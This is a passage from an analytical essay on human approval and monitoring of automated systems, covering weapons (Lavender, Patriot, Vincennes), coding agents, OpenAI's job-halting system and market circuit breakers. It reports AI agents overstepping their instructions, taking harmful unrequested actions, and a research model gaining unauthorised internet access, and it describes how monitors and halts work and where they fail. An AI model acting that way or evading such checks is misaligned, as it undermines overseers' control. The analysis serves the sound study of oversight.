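Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, a negligible difference. In their view, whatever made cadets less prone to automation bias had not made them more willing to accept good advice. But the 44 per cent is probably too high as a measure of aversion. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI adviser, so 236 cadets with five easy rounds each would produce about 524 trials with AI advice, close to the reported total of 516. That total must therefore include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet from the start. Since Kahn and colleagues count advice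 as followed only if the person switched, a cadet who was right and kept the answer seems to count as rejecting correct advice. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

Their example from military history is clearer. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, they write, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favour of their own. Aversion slows escalation when the machine's output supports shooting, but a crew escalates when it overrules output that is a reason to hold fire, as happened on the *Vincennes*.

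Pressure can make people too quick to reject a machine's proposals or too quick to approve them. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) summarises medical research in which physicians with a heavy mental load became more likely to reject an algorithm's advice, sometimes to the patient's detriment. Physicians usually have their own diagnosis to fall back on, but someone facing a stream of requests from a machine may have no opinion until each request appears, so the easiest response is to approve it.

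### The fiftieth request

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's article of August 2026. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had put the figure at 93 per cent. Such numbers sound like proof of carelessness, but a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent of them were good. The approval rate a depends on three things:

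a = 1 − br − (1 − b)f

Here b is the share of requests that are bad, r is the chance that the reviewer refuses a bad request, and f is the chance that the reviewer refuses a good one. Very different values of b, r and f can give the same approval rate, as with three imaginary reviewers who each approve 970 of 1,000 requests.

| Reviewer | Bad requests | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Bad requests approved |
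|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses at random | 30 | About 1 | About 29 | About 29 |
| Catches only the obvious ones | 200 | 30 | 0 | 170 |

Anthropic also found that users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval before starting work, so the same people can refuse a request. But users may reject a plan only because they wanted a different feature, which is little evidence of whether they would notice a dangerous command.

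To measure how often people refuse dangerous requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

This is direct evidence that people stop checking as requests accumulate, but it has limitations. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, which gave them less reason to be careful, although they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic was also studying its own product and used the results to justify a change to it.

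The refusal rate reveals little about how well users catch dangerous commands. Suppose ordinary users catch 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands and never refuse a safe one. To produce a 3 per cent refusal rate, 22 per cent of all prompts would have to be dangerous. That is implausible, so most refusals are probably of harmless commands that the user did not want.

More reliable automation may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has read hundreds of harmless requests has learned, correctly in nearly every case, that reading them is a waste of time.

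### Lavender

The best-known account of hurried approval in war is *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine *+972*. It reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. According to the passage reproduced by Longreads (*Lavender*, 2024), officers had sweeping approval early in the war to adopt the system's lists and did not have to check thoroughly why it had marked someone. One source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure that the person was male. An officer whom Hill and Gerras quote handled dozens of targets a day this way and felt that he had "zero added value as a human". *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) gives the reported error rate as up to 10 per cent.

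If this account is right, the officers lacked the time and the evidence that approval requires. Checking the target's sex could reveal that Lavender had marked a woman by mistake, but not that it had marked the wrong man. The volume of work also left little time for longer checks. Another officer spoke of 36,000 targets waiting, which would take one person 200 hours at 20 seconds each, or 6,000 hours at ten minutes each.

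The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects the account. In 2024 it told the *Guardian* that it used no AI system to identify terrorist operatives, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". In a longer statement, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls the claim that the system selects targets autonomously completely false and objects that the reports rely on unidentified sources. According to the statement, a trained analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after an assessment of that strike. The IDF also says that nobody may rely solely on a person's presence in the database.

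These accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. The IDF describes its rules, while Abraham's sources say what they did. We can't tell from a rule how long anyone spent following it, or from a few anonymous officers how common their practice was. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

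Kahn and colleagues take a third view. Citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, they say the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and they think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, the decisive human choice was the threshold commanders set in advance, and checking each target more slowly against it might have changed little. Records of when each officer opened and approved each file would help considerably to settle the dispute.

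### Remedies that researchers have tested

Skitka's group tried several remedies on 144 more students at the same simulator. Some students flew alone, and others flew with a co-pilot who helped watch the instruments while doing arithmetic. One group received the usual instructions that they could check the aid against the gauges and map, while another was told that they must. A third group also had to check, but first learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared beside every instruction from the aid.

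With the usual instructions, students followed 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, or 64 per cent. Teaching students about the errors gave the only real improvement, lowering the figure to 2.59, or 43 per cent. The order to check, the word on the screen and the co-pilot made no significant difference, and nothing reduced errors of omission. The co-pilot result fits the earlier point that two officers who watch the same screen do not provide two independent checks.

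Holding people responsible has worked less well than one might expect. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with, and an organisation cannot order people to feel accountable.

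Requiring reasons can help if the requirement applies to the riskier choice. Cenacchi and colleagues cite research in which hospital software warned physicians about a prescription and required them to justify briefly any decision to override the warning. Inappropriate prescribing fell. The equivalent for a weapon system would be to require officers to give a one-sentence justification for each approval. Making them justify each refusal instead would put the burden on the safe choice and probably raise the approval rate.

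Cenacchi and colleagues simulated psychologists reviewing an AI's diagnoses and found that a confirmation step raised acceptance of the AI's suggestions by 23 per cent. The psychologists were computer models, and the program's rules turned half-hearted overrides into acceptances, so the figure is not evidence about people. But it does illustrate how a badly placed confirmation step can produce agreement.

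At least one experiment has tested forced delay directly, though in a setting far removed from weapons. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) gave 199 people AI advice about the nutritional content of meals. One design made them wait for the advice, another asked for their own answer first, and a third showed the advice only on request. Taken together, these designs reduced people's acceptance of wrong advice, compared with displaying the advice and an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, which may explain why so few products use them. For the officer with 90 seconds, a 20-second lock on the yes button would use up more than a fifth of the time. Asking for the officer's own judgement before showing the machine's would take less time, and it resembles the order of events in the West Point experiment.

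Anthropic chose to show people fewer approval prompts. In its auto mode, a second AI model checks the coding agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look dangerous. The system goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The checker blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had planted for its testers. It stopped 800 dangerous commands that a human had approved, while humans stopped six that it had allowed. An earlier version missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions.

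Anthropic's safety systems flagged some real sessions for review. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of that difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

These results show that a machine can be a better checker than a bored human. For a human veto to work, people who see fewer prompts would need to read the remaining ones more carefully. The high rejection rate for plans, which are fewer and more consequential, hints that they might, but Anthropic did not test this.

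Such a filter would also need to be hard for an enemy to deceive and independent of the system it checks. Anthropic hid the coding agent's explanations from the checking model so that they could not lead it to a bad decision. The checking model performed worse when it saw the explanations. An officer at an approval screen, by contrast, usually sees the machine's explanation first and often sees little else.

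## Monitoring with the power to stop

A user who switches off a coding agent's approval prompts can still watch it work and press a key to interrupt it. This is a monitoring design, like the warship's gun in automatic mode with an officer beside it. For the veto to work, the person has to notice that something is happening, understand that it is wrong, decide to stop it and make the stop take effect. Together, these four steps have to take less time than the intervention window.

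If the gun's display shows a planned shot only when the track comes within range, the officer has about five seconds to stop it. Pressing the key might take one of them, leaving four for everything else. A faster key would help a little, but it wouldn't help an officer who was looking at another track.

### Long quiet periods

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before starting to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that stepped round a blank dial once a second, and to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. These double jumps came 12 times every half-hour for two hours. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) reported that watchers missed about 16 per cent of them in the first half-hour and between 26 and 28 per cent in each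 of the next three. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their early performance.

Despite this decline, tired watchers still caught nearly three jumps in four. But Mackworth's watchers knew exactly what to look for, and the jumps came every few minutes. Someone supervising a reliable weapon might wait months for a mistake, and it may be unlike any they have seen before.

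In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, observed that designers automate a process because a machine controls it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. She cited Mackworth's work as evidence that even a motivated person cannot watch a nearly unchanging display effectively for more than about half an hour. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. The operator also loses the skill to take over, because skills fade without use. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

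She also described operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A person who needs that long to understand a process can't do much in five seconds. The comparison is a bit unfair to monitors, since a plant operator has to take over the process and a monitor may only have to stop the system. But stopping is enough only where doing nothing is safe, which is not the case on a ship under attack.

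People who monitor an automated system while doing other work can miss many of its failures, and boredom is probably not the main reason. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers steer a cursor and manage fuel while an automated system corrected faults on a set of gauges. The volunteers caught only about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. Volunteers who only watched the gauges caught nearly all the missed faults. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of programmers who use AI agents, cites the same general finding and adds a problem specific to agents. Some effects of an agent's actions never appear in the code it hands over, so a programmer who checks only the code will miss them.

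People can also look at a problem without recognising it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), researchers planted faults that produced no visible error in programs people were building with an AI agent. Participants produced evidence that could have revealed the fault in only 35 of 71 cases, and in five of those they failed to see what the evidence meant. They did better in a second round, apparently because they aimed their checks better, as they did not check more often. Practice at recognising faults may therefore help a watcher more than orders to look at the screen more often.

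### Consent compared with exception

Experiments that give people the same task under both designs are rare. One is Ruff, Narayanan and Draper's *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (2002). Twelve people looked for targets with one, two or four simulated drones. They worked by manual control, by consent (approval) and by exception (monitoring). The system's advice was always right for some operators and right 95 per cent of the time for the others. Nobody told the operators which group they were in.

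Management by consent had clear performance advantages over both other designs. But the effect of each design on operators' ratings of their workload, awareness of the situation and trust in the system depended on the number of drones and the quality of the advice.

A likely reason for consent's advantage is that a request forces the operator to look. Under exception, the operator has to remember to look, which is easy to forget while supervising four drones. But 12 people is a small sample, and they had few mistakes to catch because the system was wrong only one time in 20. The task also included nothing like an opponent who fires back, so the experiment is weak evidence about escalation. Cummings and Mitchell's study of simulated bombing missions, described earlier, favored exception on a different measure, since lapses of attention hurt operators' performance least when the drones could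 fire without waiting for them. It's possible that both are right, and that exception lets one person run more machines while consent makes that person more likely to catch a bad decision.

Requiring human consent can fail differently. In *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems* (2001), Olson and Sarter had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while air traffic controllers sent them instructions. The pilots had to agree before the aircraft's automation acted. Each descent had a hidden conflict. In some, the instruction contained goals that could not both be met. In others, the instruction was sensible, but the automation was set to carry it out in the wrong way.

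Pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially when they were short of time. They were worst at spotting the automation's faulty plans, and worst of all when it was going to do more than they had asked. A pilot who expects a change of altitude checks the altitude, but may not think to check whether the speed will also change.

These pilots easily noticed the request because it was waiting for them, but they had difficulty understanding it. A monitor with the same display would face that difficulty as well as the problem of noticing. Olson and Sarter didn't include an exception condition, so we can only guess how much worse a monitor would do. In their earlier survey, *Automation Management Strategies* (2000), airline pilots generally preferred consent but were more willing to accept exception when they were busy or rushed. People may therefore give up the request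 for approval when they are also least able to catch a mistake without one.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units destroyed two friendly aircraft. On the night of 22 March, a unit in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing its crew of two. On 2 April, another unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot.

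*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry into the first case. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because the criteria for that class were broad enough to include a Tornado coming in to land. The battery sent an electronic query to the aircraft's identification equipment but got no answer, probably because the equipment had failed. The Patriot crew then launched, as their rules allowed. Their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of who was in the air. They had been trained to react quickly and to trust the system.

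According to the board, the crew had about a minute to decide. The board thought that if they had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. If so, waiting a little longer would have corrected the machine's mistake without anyone having to recognize it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, gives a much shorter time of less than ten seconds from detection to impact. It takes this figure from *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on the system for the US Army. The crew could not have had a minute to decide if impact came within ten seconds of detection, so the two figures conflict unless they start from different events. The board investigated this accident in detail, which is a reason to prefer its figure. The crew's trouble was lack of time if they had ten seconds, but lack of information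 and of any reason to doubt the screen if they had a minute.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the whole campaign in its *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Patriot System Performance* (2005). It described the Patriot's operation by its crews as largely automatic, which suited heavy missile attacks, but Iraq's attacks were light. The Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles in about a month, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each hostile missile. With that many chances for error, even a very reliable classifier will sometimes identify a friendly aircraft as hostile. The task force wanted operators to have more involvement and control.

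After the Tornado shootdown, the Army ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would require one more deliberate human step. According to ARI's account of Hawley's work, the tactical director, who was the officer in charge, later ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare. The system was still set to engage automatically, and it fired, causing the second shootdown. Hawley thought the director either did not know this would happen or had forgotten it under stress.

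The veto point the Army had added worked as designed, because nothing could fire until a human gave an order. But the director was mistaken about which order that was. The mode was unchanged, but the last chance to stop a shot had moved one step earlier, from the shot itself to the preparation for it.

ARI uses these cases to argue that human supervision "on the loop" becomes rubber-stamping. They support a narrower claim, that a nominal power to intervene is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the machine will do next. The Tornado crew launched the missile themselves, which looks more like a bad approval than a failure to interrupt. In the F/A-18 case, a human released an automatic system without understanding its state. Neither case involved someone who watched a machine go wrong and was too slow to stop it.

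### Operators who interrupt too much

American military researchers found the opposite behaviour in simulations of robot swarms. Smithsonian magazine's *Human Interruption Slows Down Military Robots in Simulations* describes a 2020 account of a programme run by the US Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The simulated units combined a few hundred soldiers with swarms of AI-controlled drones and ground robots, which could identify threats and organise themselves to respond. The soldiers could take part, for example by looking at photographs and video of a target before the system fired.

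One of the programme's experts told the trade publication Breaking Defense that the humans "constantly want to interrupt" the machines. The interruptions slowed the units so much that they lost to units with less human involvement. The expert concluded that an army that limits its AI to human speed will lose. Another scientist thought that human interference could also deprive the force of some of the AI's more inventive tactics.

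The account contains no figures on how often the soldiers interrupted, how long each interruption took or how many interruptions were right. It also mixes approval, in which a person looks at a picture before the system may fire, with monitoring, in which a person interrupts a swarm's manoeuvre. Either could have caused most of the delay.

Even with better figures, the argument would depend on what counts as losing. In a battle already under way, interrupting a force probably does hurt it against an equally fast enemy, unless the interruptions prevent enough mistakes to make up for the delay. If the simulated AI never mistook a school bus for a troop carrier, interrupting it could only have been a disadvantage. Before a battle has started, a slower response may prevent one, and a simulation that begins with the two sides fighting cannot measure that benefit.

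The results led the computer scientist Stuart Russell to expect that partial autonomy and human oversight would "evaporate almost immediately under the pressure of war", with armies going to full autonomy wherever they could. He proposed allowing full autonomy only for a few large-scale systems and banning it in weapons aimed at people. Smithsonian magazine also quotes Peter Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, on the precedent of the United States, which opposed Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War but adopted it against Japan after Pearl Harbor.

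The Patriot crews and the soldiers in the swarm simulations had similar powers but used them very differently. Training is one plausible reason, since the Army had taught its Patriot crews to trust their system. How often people stop a machine probably depends as much on what they have learned to expect of it as on whether they can stop it.

### From approving to interrupting

Much better data are available for programmers, though the stakes are lower. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how users of Claude Code supervise it as they gain experience. Manual approval was still the default at the time. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, on about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around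 ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. This reading is sensible, and it counts against the idea that people who stop approving each step also stop paying attention. But the figures don't measure how many interruptions caught anything dangerous. An interruption to change a button's colour counts the same as one that prevents the deletion of a database. People who keep using the program may also differ from those who give up after ten sessions.

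Both short and long turns are hard to monitor. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so half ended before a person who needed a minute to understand the situation could have intervened. The 99.9th percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. That is longer than the half-hour for which Bainbridge thought people could stay attentive, though presumably most users were doing something else by then.

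*SWE-chat* (2026), which collected real conversations with coding agents, found that users interrupted the agent in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns but objected after it had finished in response to roughly 46 per cent of prompts. About nine corrections in ten therefore came too late to prevent the action. This hardly matters for most code, because the user can restore the old version. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its interface for developers were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A naval officer who objects too late cannot undo the action so easily.

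The agent can also help notice problems. On the hardest tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as humans interrupted it. Stopping to ask moves the doubtful case from monitoring to approval, so the human does not need to have been watching. But this works only if the machine recognises its own uncertainty. The Patriot system that mistook a Tornado jet for a missile registered no uncertainty, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

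People were also less involved in harder work, having some part in 87 per cent of the simplest actions taken through the developer interface but only 67 per cent of the most complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. In August 2026 it made its automated check the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, so the move away from approval no longer depends on how experienced the user is. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

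### A halt within 35 seconds

A keystroke can stop an agent on one's own computer, but stopping a job that runs across a company's data centres is harder, and OpenAI has built a central system for it. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks every job in which a model produces output for research, including training and testing, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system breaks down, the models' output also stops. That is a sound choice for research, where an unnecessary stop wastes money and time, but it would be dangerous for a gun defending a ship.

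Control Room is one of the precautions in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. A summary in Japanese, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains why stopping a model can take up to 35 seconds. The computers that run the models check whether they still have permission to produce output and store the answer for a short while, so a job can continue briefly after someone has withdrawn permission. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

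Thirty-five seconds is a short time for a person, but a large group of agents can do a lot in it. The same summary mentions that OpenAI once set 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem. If each agent acted every two seconds, the group would take about 175,000 actions between the order and the halt. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the agents can reach, and OpenAI now keeps its frontier training cut off from the internet.

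The halt covers only the last of the monitor's four steps. In September 2026 one of OpenAI's research models gained limited access to the internet. The monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the company stopped the job only after two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reports. Most of that time passed after the person opened the alert. A 35-second halt would have made a large difference if people spent that time finding a way to shut the job down, but almost no difference if they spent it working out what had happened and whether to stop. OpenAI has since set jobs to stop automatically when an internet connection is detected, so a human no longer makes that decision.

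### A legal minimum for deciding

The US directive on autonomous weapons sets no minimum time for human judgment. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. Commanders could waive the rule for operational need but would have to notify Congress, and some defensive systems would be exempt. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* presents five seconds as a minimum that the armed services could raise, with longer waits where many civilians are present or the effects are hard to reverse.

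The number comes mainly from research on drivers who take back control from an automated car. ARI reads that research as showing that people cannot form even a minimal picture of a situation in under three seconds, and that extra time brings little benefit after about seven. In ARI's source, *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people short animated clips of traffic and then asked them to place the cars on a plan of the road. People's judgments of the cars' positions stopped improving at between 7 and 12 seconds, but their judgments of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. An officer who has to tell a missile from a helicopter needs to judge speed as well as position, and deciding whether to kill someone is harder than looking at traffic, so five seconds may be far too short.

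The upper limit has a different weakness. ARI cites combat identification research in which soldiers became worse at telling friend from foe when position updates were delayed by about ten seconds. This finding concerns old information, which is not a problem for an officer who thinks for ten seconds in front of a display that keeps updating.

The main objection to any minimum delay is that it makes a force slower than an enemy who doesn't observe one. ARI concedes that a five-second minimum would be a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded systems that engage at machine speed. It replies that American forces already face communication delays, and that even fast systems such as Aegis and Patriot give their operators a few seconds. This is only partly convincing, because a new delay would add to the existing ones.

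How much the wait would slow a force depends on when the recommendation appears. If the warship's system recommends firing as soon as the missile clears the horizon, the wait ends long before the missile comes within the gun's range and causes no delay. If the recommendation comes only when the missile reaches the edge of that range, the wait uses up all the available time. A law requiring the wait could therefore push designers to show planned actions earlier, which would help the officer more than the five seconds would. In a rapid exchange, the effect would be modest. In the earlier ten-step example, a five-second wait on one side would lengthen the exchange from 20 seconds to 45.

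ARI would exempt weapons that intercept incoming munitions, because physics limits how long they can wait. This exemption is hard to avoid, but it might have covered both of the Patriot engagements that the proposal relies on, because it would depend on the same classification that was wrong. The system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the F/A-18 was shot down in an engagement against what appeared to be a ballistic missile. If the board of inquiry's figure of one minute is right, the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado also had 12 times the proposed minimum. A longer compulsory wait might have saved the aircraft by giving its flight path time to change, but a crew facing a real anti-radiation missile could not have waited that long.

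The waiver has a similar problem. Commanders under heavy attack have the most reason to ask for one, but their operators also have the most tracks to check and the least time to check them.

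## Automatic pauses and what markets show about them

A stock or futures exchange can stop all its traders at once with a circuit breaker, a rule that halts activity when a measured quantity crosses a set limit. If the price falls too far, for example, the exchange's computer stops matching buyers with sellers without waiting for anyone to notice a problem.

An automatic trading halt is not a human veto point, because people make their decision earlier, when they choose the limit that triggers it. Nobody judges the sale that sets off the halt, and nobody can let trading continue because a particular fall is justified. The people who chose the limit pre-delegated the power to stop trading, much as a commander who switches on an autonomous weapon pre-delegates the power to fire.

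People may still use the time an automatic pause provides. IFLR's *PRIMER* quotes Stacey Cunningham, then president of the New York Stock Exchange, as writing that a pause gives investors "time to absorb information". Whether they have enough time to do that depends largely on the length of the pause, which ranges from five seconds to the rest of the day.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published a joint report on this crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in *The Flash Crash* and add their own analysis of the trading records. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was then worth a little over $50,000.

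At 2:32 p.m. New York time, on a day when markets were already unsettled, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It used a program designed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

That instruction made a feedback loop possible. If the market had traded 10,000 contracts in the last minute, the program would try to sell 900. If other traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until the volume doubled, the program would try to sell 1,800, even though no new buyers had arrived.

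The first buyers included high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within seconds, and arbitrageurs, who spread the fall to the stock market by buying cheap E-minis and selling the matching shares. But the high-frequency traders and similar middlemen together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the sale, and they soon began selling too. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, according to the regulators, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

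By 2:45:28 the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buyers' standing orders covered fewer than 1,050, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. At that moment a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Stop orders are instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level, and the safeguard is triggered when executing a cascade of them would move the price by more than six index points, a little over half a per cent. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange executed none. Trading then reopened with an auction, as it does each morning.

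Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, calculate that the E-mini lost nearly 5 per cent in the three and a half minutes before the pause, or about 1.4 per cent a minute. The E-mini began to rise almost as soon as trading resumed, and by 2:55 it had returned to its earlier level. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while the price was rising.

The pause applied only to futures, and some shares kept falling. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then recovered to $39.51 by 2:50. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40.

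### Did the pause cause the recovery?

CME Group (2010) credited its pause with "ultimately leading to the market rally". The timing fits, and the pause could have worked in several ways. For five seconds, the high-frequency traders couldn't pass contracts to one another, which also cut the volume that the fund's program was following. Buyers could place orders without the price moving, and the auction then matched those orders at a single price. None of this needs a person, and five seconds is hardly long enough for a person to do much. If the pause did cause the recovery, it is evidence that interrupting machines can help, but we can infer little from it about human deliberation.

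But the safeguard took effect when almost no buyers were left, which is also when a price is likely to be near its lowest, so some recovery would be expected even without a pause. The recovery was also incomplete. According to FIA, a futures industry association, CFTC staff found that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of orders waiting near the current price stayed much lower than before.

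Aldrich and colleagues offer a rival explanation. Public reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 started arriving late at about the time the crash began, and the delay kept growing. Traders who saw these stale prices may have pulled out because they could no longer trust their data. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Aldrich and colleagues call these observations "preliminary and tenuous". They also allow that the pause may have been necessary for the data problem to clear up, in which case both explanations would be partly right.

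Simulated markets can recover quickly because of how their traders behave. In *Rock around the Clock* (2014), the fast traders cancel and replace their orders so often that their quotes always reflect current conditions, which helps the price recover. When the modellers made those traders cancel less often, there were fewer crashes but slower recoveries. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes, modelled on the one in 2010, makes the price fall 9.2 per cent and recover within minutes. Models like these can't establish what happened in 2010, but they make it harder to treat a fast recovery as a sign that a pause worked.

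The pause probably helped, but how much is unknown because nobody can rerun that afternoon without it. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee to the two regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after big news.

A five-second pause may also be too short for newer trading programs. The AI agents in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* are built on language models and decide once every 240 seconds, a delay the researchers measured in a real trading system. Such an agent could start and finish a decision without detecting a five-second pause, and the E-mini's entire fall before trading paused took less time than one of these decisions.

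### Today's rules

American exchanges had a market-wide circuit breaker in 2010, but it triggered only if the Dow Jones index fell 10 per cent, and the Dow fell slightly less than that. The exchanges have since lowered the threshold and added breakers for single stocks. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a US government guide for investors, gives the current rules.

| Breaker | Limit | What happens |
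|---|---|---|
| Whole market, levels 1 and 2 | S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous close before 3:25 p.m. | All trading stops for 15 minutes |
| Whole market, level 3 | S&P 500 falls 20% at any time of day | All trading stops until the next day |
| Large company's stock above $3 | Price stays for 15 seconds at a limit 5% from its recent average | That stock stops for five minutes |
| Smaller company's stock above $3 | The same, with a limit of 10% | That stock stops for five minutes |

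The recent average covers the last five minutes. For a large company's stock averaging $25, the exchanges refuse any trade below $23.75 or above $26.25. If the cheapest offer to sell is at $23.75, traders have 15 seconds to buy at that price or withdraw the offer. Otherwise the five-minute pause begins.

In 2025 stocks and funds reached a limit 97,195 times, but only 10,763 pauses followed, about 43 every trading day, according to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). In nearly nine cases out of ten, the price left the limit within 15 seconds and avoided a pause. About 65 per cent of the pauses were in shares of smaller companies priced at $3 or more. The committee, which consists of the exchanges and the brokers' regulator, saw no need to adjust the limits. Some of the prices that avoided a pause would have recovered anyway, but the near misses allow a comparison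 that the flash crash doesn't. A researcher could compare stocks that left the limit after 14 seconds with those that stayed one second longer and were paused.

Because the average moves with the price, the single-stock breaker responds to how fast a price falls more than to how far. A stock that falls steadily by 1 per cent a minute stays only about 2.5 per cent below its five-minute average, so it loses 45 per cent in an hour without ever reaching a 5 per cent limit. A large company's stock that fell exactly as the E-mini did before the pause would probably not have reached its limit either.

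The market-wide breaker, by contrast, measures the total fall since the previous day's close, regardless of speed. On 6 May 2010 the S&P 500 fell more than 8 per cent below its previous close, so today's rule would have stopped all trading for 15 minutes, about as long as the market actually took to recover.

The exchanges are now extending trading into the night, when there are fewer buyers and sellers. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved price limits for the hours from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., which the exchanges expected to introduce on 6 December 2026. The limits are 20 per cent above and below recent prices, and at least $3 away from them for most stocks. The exchange that lists a stock may halt it, for example if orders keep arriving outside the limits, but reaching a limit does not itself pause trading. A halted stock stays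 halted for the rest of the night. The decision to stop trading is therefore left to the exchange's judgement, which brings the night session closer to a monitoring design.

### The halts of August 2015 and March 2020

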